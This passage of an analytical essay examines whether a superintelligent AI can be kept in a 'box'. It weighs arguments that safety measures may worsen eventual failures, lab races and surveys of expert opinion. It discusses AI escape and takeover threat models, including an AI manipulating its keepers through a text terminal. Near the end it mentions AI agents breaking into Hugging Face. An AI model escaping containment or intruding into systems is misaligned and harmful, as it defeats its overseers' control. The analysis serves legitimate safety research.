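A more radical objection is that safety measures can increase the damage an AI eventually does. In *AI safety*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) compare the situation to that of a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. If she gets it, she will climb higher before falling, and may die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who is sure she will fall should refuse to give her the chalk.

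The version about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

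The argument's conclusion is that people should not adopt the safety measures. The argument does not apply to all precautions, since sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present it as a puzzle with a highly implausible conclusion, and ask which premise to give up.

They think safety is unlikely to improve faster than danger grows. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Preventing all harm also takes far more precision than causing some, just as hitting the bullseye is harder than hitting the board. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched, chance would sometimes put danger ahead, and the later this happened, the more powerful the AI would be.

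A numerical example shows how strong the argument is if its premises hold. Suppose that an AI's power doubles every year and that the damage it would do is proportional to its power. Without a box it fails after one year and does 10 units of damage, while with a box it fails after four years and does 80. If people have a chance *q* of using the extra three years to prevent the failure, the expected damage with the box is 80(1 − *q*), which is less than 10 only if *q* is more than 87.5%. Even if *q* were an optimistic 50%, the expected damage with the box would be 40 units, so it would be better not to use it.

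But this result depends on the AI becoming more capable during the delay. If its keepers stop improving it once it is boxed, it will still do 10 units of damage when the box fails, so any chance of success makes the box worthwhile. *AI 2040* and the company roadmap both include such a pause, so the third premise does not apply to them while the pause holds. It would apply to a laboratory that treats a good box as permission to train a stronger AI every few months.

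The second premise also has a limit. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that once the climber is high enough for a fall to kill her, climbing further makes little difference. Similarly, if an AI can already kill everyone, a later failure is not much worse than an earlier one, so a delay with even a small chance of success is better than no delay. Cappelen and colleagues reply that an AI could do worse things than kill everyone, such as torture people for ever.

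The hardest premise to defend is that the box is certain to fail, since the keepers can switch the AI off before it does. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that a final catastrophe is certain, because a superintelligence might ignore people. That possibility is also a reason to doubt that it must kill 10,000 of them. A LessWrong commenter on *AI safety* pointed out that the main safety measure people like Yudkowsky want is a halt, which is more like asking the climber to come down. Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some kinds of AI research as one policy that might follow from their argument.

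### A twelve-month box and a three-month lead

A laboratory that stops making its AI more capable can't prevent its rivals from continuing. Suppose its AI reaches a dangerous level of capability today and its box will hold for 12 months, but a rival that uses no box will reach the same level in three months. The laboratory will have the only AI of this kind for just those three months. After that, an equally dangerous AI will be running without a box, even if the laboratory's own box holds for the full 12 months.

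If the laboratory's box lasts *B* months, the rival is *L* months behind, and the rival's own box lasts *R* months, the first uncontained AI appears after

min(*B*, *L* + *R*) months.

If the rival has no box, *R* is zero and the answer is min(12, 3) = 3. The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time.

| Change | First uncontained AI |
|---|---|
| None: the rival has no box | after 3 months |
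| The laboratory's box lasts 24 months instead of 12 | after 3 months |
| The rival uses a box that lasts 3 months | after 6 months |
| The rival uses a box that lasts 12 months | after 12 months |
| The rival agrees to stop before reaching this level | after 12 months |
| The rival stops, and the laboratory switches its AI off before its box fails | none while the agreement lasts |

The laboratory gains nothing by making its own box last twice as long, but it doubles the time available if it gets the rival to use even a poor box. This is a good reason to give away designs for cheap boxes. With many rivals, though, every one of them has to use a box. If ten rivals reach the dangerous level and each independently has a 90% chance of using a box, the chance that all ten do is only 35%.

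Three months is a realistic figure for some rivals. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) was 93 days behind the best public closed models. The gap had been 64 days when that model's weights came out a month earlier. An open-weight model is the clearest example of an AI without a box, because its developer can't recall the copies.

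Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the measure. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. These estimates compare general test scores, which may not reflect an AI's ability to escape a box. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had private models with the same scores earlier, which would make the real lead longer. But another closed laboratory could be only weeks behind.

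A box might also slow the rivals down. Some of them train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, and some may steal code or the models themselves. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would make slower progress if American companies had less capable models for them to copy. A laboratory could have a similar effect by keeping its best AI in a box and publishing none of its outputs, if it also kept thieves out. If this doubled the time the rival needed to catch up, the laboratory would have six months to itself instead of three.

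The nine months after the rival catches up still have some value. The laboratory's own AI is not adding to the danger, and its staff can keep studying it and share what they learn with the rival, though the rival may not use it. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a company that deliberately stops improving its AI, lets itself be overtaken and spends everything on safety methods for others to use. They call this "self immolation" and think chief executives are quite unlikely to allow it. Alexander opposes asking careful companies to stop unilaterally with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

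An agreement to stop would give the laboratory the full 12 months, and more if the laboratory stopped too. But agreements can fail. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and that the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026. *AI 2040* assumes that China might hide 1.5% of its computing power from inspectors, and estimates that a secret project of that size would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. That would be enough time for most of what the optimists want to do, but *AI 2040* puts the chance of such an agreement at only 5% to 20%.

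## How much agreement can be shown

Yampolskiy's claim of a general consensus can be tested only by finding out what researchers think, not by arguing about whether boxes work. The surveys that come closest included no question about whether a box could hold a superintelligence. In one of them, though, four out of five respondents thought laboratories should box dangerous models.

### What would count as evidence

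The most direct evidence of agreement would be a survey with a clearly defined population, a high response rate and a precise question. "Can we box a superintelligence?" is too vague, because a "no" could mean that every useful box leaks (the zero-leak claim), that no box holds a superintelligence forever (the permanence claim) or that no box holds a dangerous AI long enough to matter (the no-useful-time claim). A better survey would ask whether respondents agree with a statement that specifies the AI, the box and the period, such as "A superintelligence that tried to leave a computer with no network and one text terminal would succeed within a year."

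A systematic review could also help, if its authors searched the literature by stated rules and recorded where each paper stood on the claim. They would have to count people as well as papers, or someone who published the same opinion ten times would count as ten researchers.

No fixed percentage turns a majority into a consensus. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) found a "broad consensus" for a list of safety practices with average support of 85%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used the same phrase for a statement that 57% of respondents accepted and 21% rejected.

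A joint statement shows what its signatories accept, but not how many people declined to sign. Its drafters may also soften the wording until everyone can agree to it. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement, which Field quotes, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It doesn't mention boxing, so people could sign it whether or not they thought a superintelligent AI could be boxed.

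### What the surveys asked

In the spring of 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey, and 51 responded. One of its 50 statements was that laboratories trying to build AGI should "contain models with sufficiently dangerous capabilities (e.g. via boxing or air-gapping)". Of the respondents, 27 strongly agreed and 14 somewhat agreed, 80% in total, while three disagreed.

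This support doesn't depend much on who chose to reply. Even if all 41 people who didn't respond had disagreed, 45% of the original 92 would still have been in favour. But Schuett and colleagues picked the 92 for their expertise and availability, so they may not represent the whole field.

The statement was about what laboratories should do, not whether the box would hold. People could agree with it whether they expect every box to fail eventually or think a good box would last forever. But someone who believes that no box can hold a dangerous AI long enough to be useful would have little reason to agree, unless they thought a futile precaution was still worth taking. The result is therefore some evidence against a consensus on that belief, but it doesn't show whether there is a consensus that every box eventually fails.

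Field surveyed a broader group. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied. They rated nine statements, none of them about boxing. The nearest was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", which 35% accepted. Field took the statements from the main objections to AI safety in 42 earlier interviews with AI experts, so the idea of keeping an AI in a box was apparently not among the most common objections.

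An off switch is a different safeguard from a box, so people who doubt that they could always switch an AI off might still trust a box to hold it for a while. The low response rate also makes the result uncertain. The 35% is about 39 people, and the figure for all 1,090 people emailed could be anywhere from under 4% to 93%, depending on how those who didn't reply would have answered.

Safety researchers rejected the statement about the off switch most firmly, with an average of 1.29 on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). But every average that Field gives for this group is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that only seven people answered. If so, their ratings must add up to nine, and none of them can have agreed with the statement. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

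Field also found two clusters of opinion, one that AI is a controllable tool and the other that it is an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. The second cluster was more likely to include safety researchers. A claim about what "researchers" believe may therefore hold for safety specialists but not for machine learning researchers in general.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical services and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The survey did not include boxing among the measures or ask about superintelligence. One of the measures closest to boxing was filtering a model's inputs and outputs, which between 51% and 84% of the experts considered effective, depending on the risk. Such filters can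 stop a person from getting dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, but the experts' approval of them is weak evidence about whether a box would stop an AI that tried to escape.

Uuk and colleagues described the survey by Schuett and colleagues as the only earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices. By then, Yampolskiy had been writing about a consensus for 12 years.

### Interviews, reviews and joint statements

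McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the safety research organisation FAR AI. His standard questions covered human-level AI, existential catastrophe and what the safety community should do, but none was about boxing a superintelligence. He concluded that the field was "more split on many important questions" than an outsider might think. Seven of the 17 broadly accepted the story in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, and two explicitly disagreed with it.

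One of the interviewees, Adam Gleave, came close to discussing whether an AI can be boxed. *Big Picture AI Safety* recounts that he answered the objection that an AI is only "a brain in a vat" by arguing that the world is quite vulnerable. He argued that even an AI no more capable than he is could be a serious danger if it could copy itself and run cheaply. This argument is about what could happen if an AI escaped, so a person could accept it and conclude that laboratories need better containment.

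Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, was available for an interview. McLean considered this a serious gap, and the interviews probably left out some of the people most pessimistic about boxing.

Among literature reviews, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* describes the disagreement most directly. It treats the question of whether people can control a superintelligence as unresolved, and reports that many scholars believe control is achievable in practice, while an "uncontrollability camp" considers it impossible or infeasible. For the first view it cites only a 2018 essay by Baumann, whose title is about alignment, and for the second only one work by Yampolskiy. The review used database searches and explicit screening rules, but it covered AI safety as a whole and did not count how many researchers held each view.

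*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that comes closer to Yampolskiy's position. Its members generally hold that if anyone activates a superintelligence before solving alignment, people will never regain control of it. The review also attributes to this school the idea that such an AI could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, which would defeat the box in the locked room. Since this is only one of the three doctrines, the review is evidence that some people hold this opinion, but not that it is generally shared.

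The closest thing to a joint statement on containment is a pair of reports from meetings in Singapore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, think safety researchers should work on. The priorities include confining AI agents to sandboxes and control methods that are harder for an AI to undermine.

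The previous year's edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), explicitly discusses control of superintelligence. It proposes combining several methods of control and estimating the chance that they would succeed together, which suggests that not all its contributors believed the chance was zero. However, it also mentions Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics that a controller must be at least as expressive as the thing it controls. That is close to Yampolskiy's suggestion that a lower intelligence may be unable to box a higher one.

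Both reports record agreement about what to study, not about what the studies will find. Bengio and colleagues add that the contributors don't all agree on how to rank the priorities. The official *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) is more cautious still, attributing concern about keeping reliable control of autonomous AI to "some researchers".

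### Where named researchers stand

There is no survey on the question, so the best evidence is what individuals have written. The table compares their statements with the zero-leak, permanence and no-useful-time claims. "Implied" means that a position is inferred from what the person recommends or argues, rather than stated directly. "Not said" means that the source in the last column does not make the person's position clear, though they may have made it clear elsewhere.

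| Researcher | Zero-leak | Permanence | No-useful-time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | not said | accepts | rejects (implied) | *On Controllability of AI*; *The AI containment problem* |
| David Chalmers | accepts | accepts | rejects for early AI (implied) | his 2010 paper on the singularity |
| Vernor Vinge | not said | accepts | not said | *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, which reports his argument |
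| Eliezer Yudkowsky | not said | accepts (implied) | not said | *Re: AI-Box Experiments* |
| Nick Bostrom | not said | accepts | accepts for a superintelligence, rejects for earlier AI (both implied) | Hot Air |
| András Kornai | not said | accepts | not said | *On Controllability of AI*, which quotes him |
| Telmo Menezes | not said | accepts | not said | *On Controllability of AI*, which quotes him |
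| James Babcock and János Kramár | not said | accepts | rejects (implied) | Babcock and colleagues; *The AGI Containment Problem* |
| Alexey Turchin | not said | accepts | rejects (implied) | *Catching Treacherous Turn* |
| Stuart Armstrong | not said | not said | rejects (implied) | *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* |
| Eric Drexler | not said | not said | rejects (implied) | *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, which reports his proposal |
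| Daniel Kokotajlo and Ryan Greenblatt | not said | not said | rejects (implied) | *AI 2040* |
| Yann LeCun | not said | not said | not said | Field, who reports that he sees almost no risk |

Alfonseca and colleagues are not in the table because their theorem is about predicting harm and doesn't commit them to any of the three claims.

Ten people in the table accept the permanence claim and nobody rejects it. This is the best support for Yampolskiy's sentence, but nine of the ten are Yampolskiy himself, two of his co-authors and six people he has quoted or cited on the subject. Even ten people drawn at random would not be enough to show a consensus. If 26% of the field rejected the claim, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) that all ten accepted it.

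The no-useful-time claim has much less support. Bostrom nearly accepts it, but only for an AI that is already superintelligent. Most of the others recommend or design boxes, which would make little sense if they thought boxes could gain no useful time. Only Chalmers clearly takes a position on the zero-leak claim.

LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, disagrees with Yampolskiy about the risk itself. According to Field, LeCun puts the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. LeCun's estimate is compatible with any opinion about whether a superintelligence can be boxed. Someone who expects no dangerous superintelligence has little reason to ask whether a box could hold one, and might well think it couldn't.

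Other people's estimates of catastrophe can't fill the gaps in the table either, because people with different views about boxing can give the same estimate. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%. Suppose that a catastrophe requires someone to build a dangerous AI and the AI to get out of its box. Someone who is sure the AI will be built but gives it a 50% chance of escaping will arrive at 50%, and so will someone who sees a 50% chance of it being built but is sure it would escape. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says there is no standard method for making such estimates.

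### Why agreement can look wider than it is

The early literature on boxing was small, and its authors relied on one another's work. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software* (2018), a critical review of containment, introduces the idea by citing three works, all co-written by Yampolskiy. The clearest example of this pattern is Yampolskiy's sentence about the consensus, which cites his own earlier paper.

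Counting publications can overstate agreement, because several may rely on the same source. Vinge argued against confinement in a 1993 essay. Yampolskiy cited that argument in 2012, and he and his co-authors cited it again in 2017. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* then cited both Vinge and the 2017 paper for the statement that confinement is not an ideal long-term solution.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) still cites *Thinking inside the box*, the 2017 guidelines and the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues. Researchers may keep citing these works because they find them the most useful on the subject. But a citation shows only that an author knew of a work, not that they agreed with it.

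Silence is also easy to misread. McLean warns that interviewees who did not raise a view did not necessarily disagree with it, though their silence doesn't show agreement either. A literature search misses people who have never written about boxing AI, perhaps because they think it is obviously hopeless, consider superintelligence a fantasy, or find another problem more interesting.

Many AI researchers may have no opinion on whether a superintelligent AI can be boxed. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Instrumental convergence is the main argument that a boxed AI would try to escape, so people who don't know it probably haven't thought much about whether the AI would succeed.

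The field has also changed since 2012. In 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy thought it might be many decades before anyone built a general AI smart enough to be worrying. Schuett and colleagues wrote that AGI, once a fringe subject, had reached mainstream politics by 2023. Many people who now work on containment took no part in the debate Yampolskiy summarised, and they work on systems that did not exist then.

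They also tend to ask different questions. *Containment Verification* sorts safety methods by whether they act on the AI or on its container, and by whether their guarantees come from experiments or from proof. It says current AI control methods limit how often attacks succeed but don't stop all of them. It also recommends putting an ordinary sandbox beneath the verified software to limit the damage from any failure the proof doesn't cover. A researcher who thinks in these terms could agree that no box is perfect and still find "impossible" an unhelpful description of the problem.

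Researchers may have become more pessimistic about boxes after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The surveys by Schuett, Uuk and Field and their colleagues all came before that incident, so they can't show whether it changed researchers' views.
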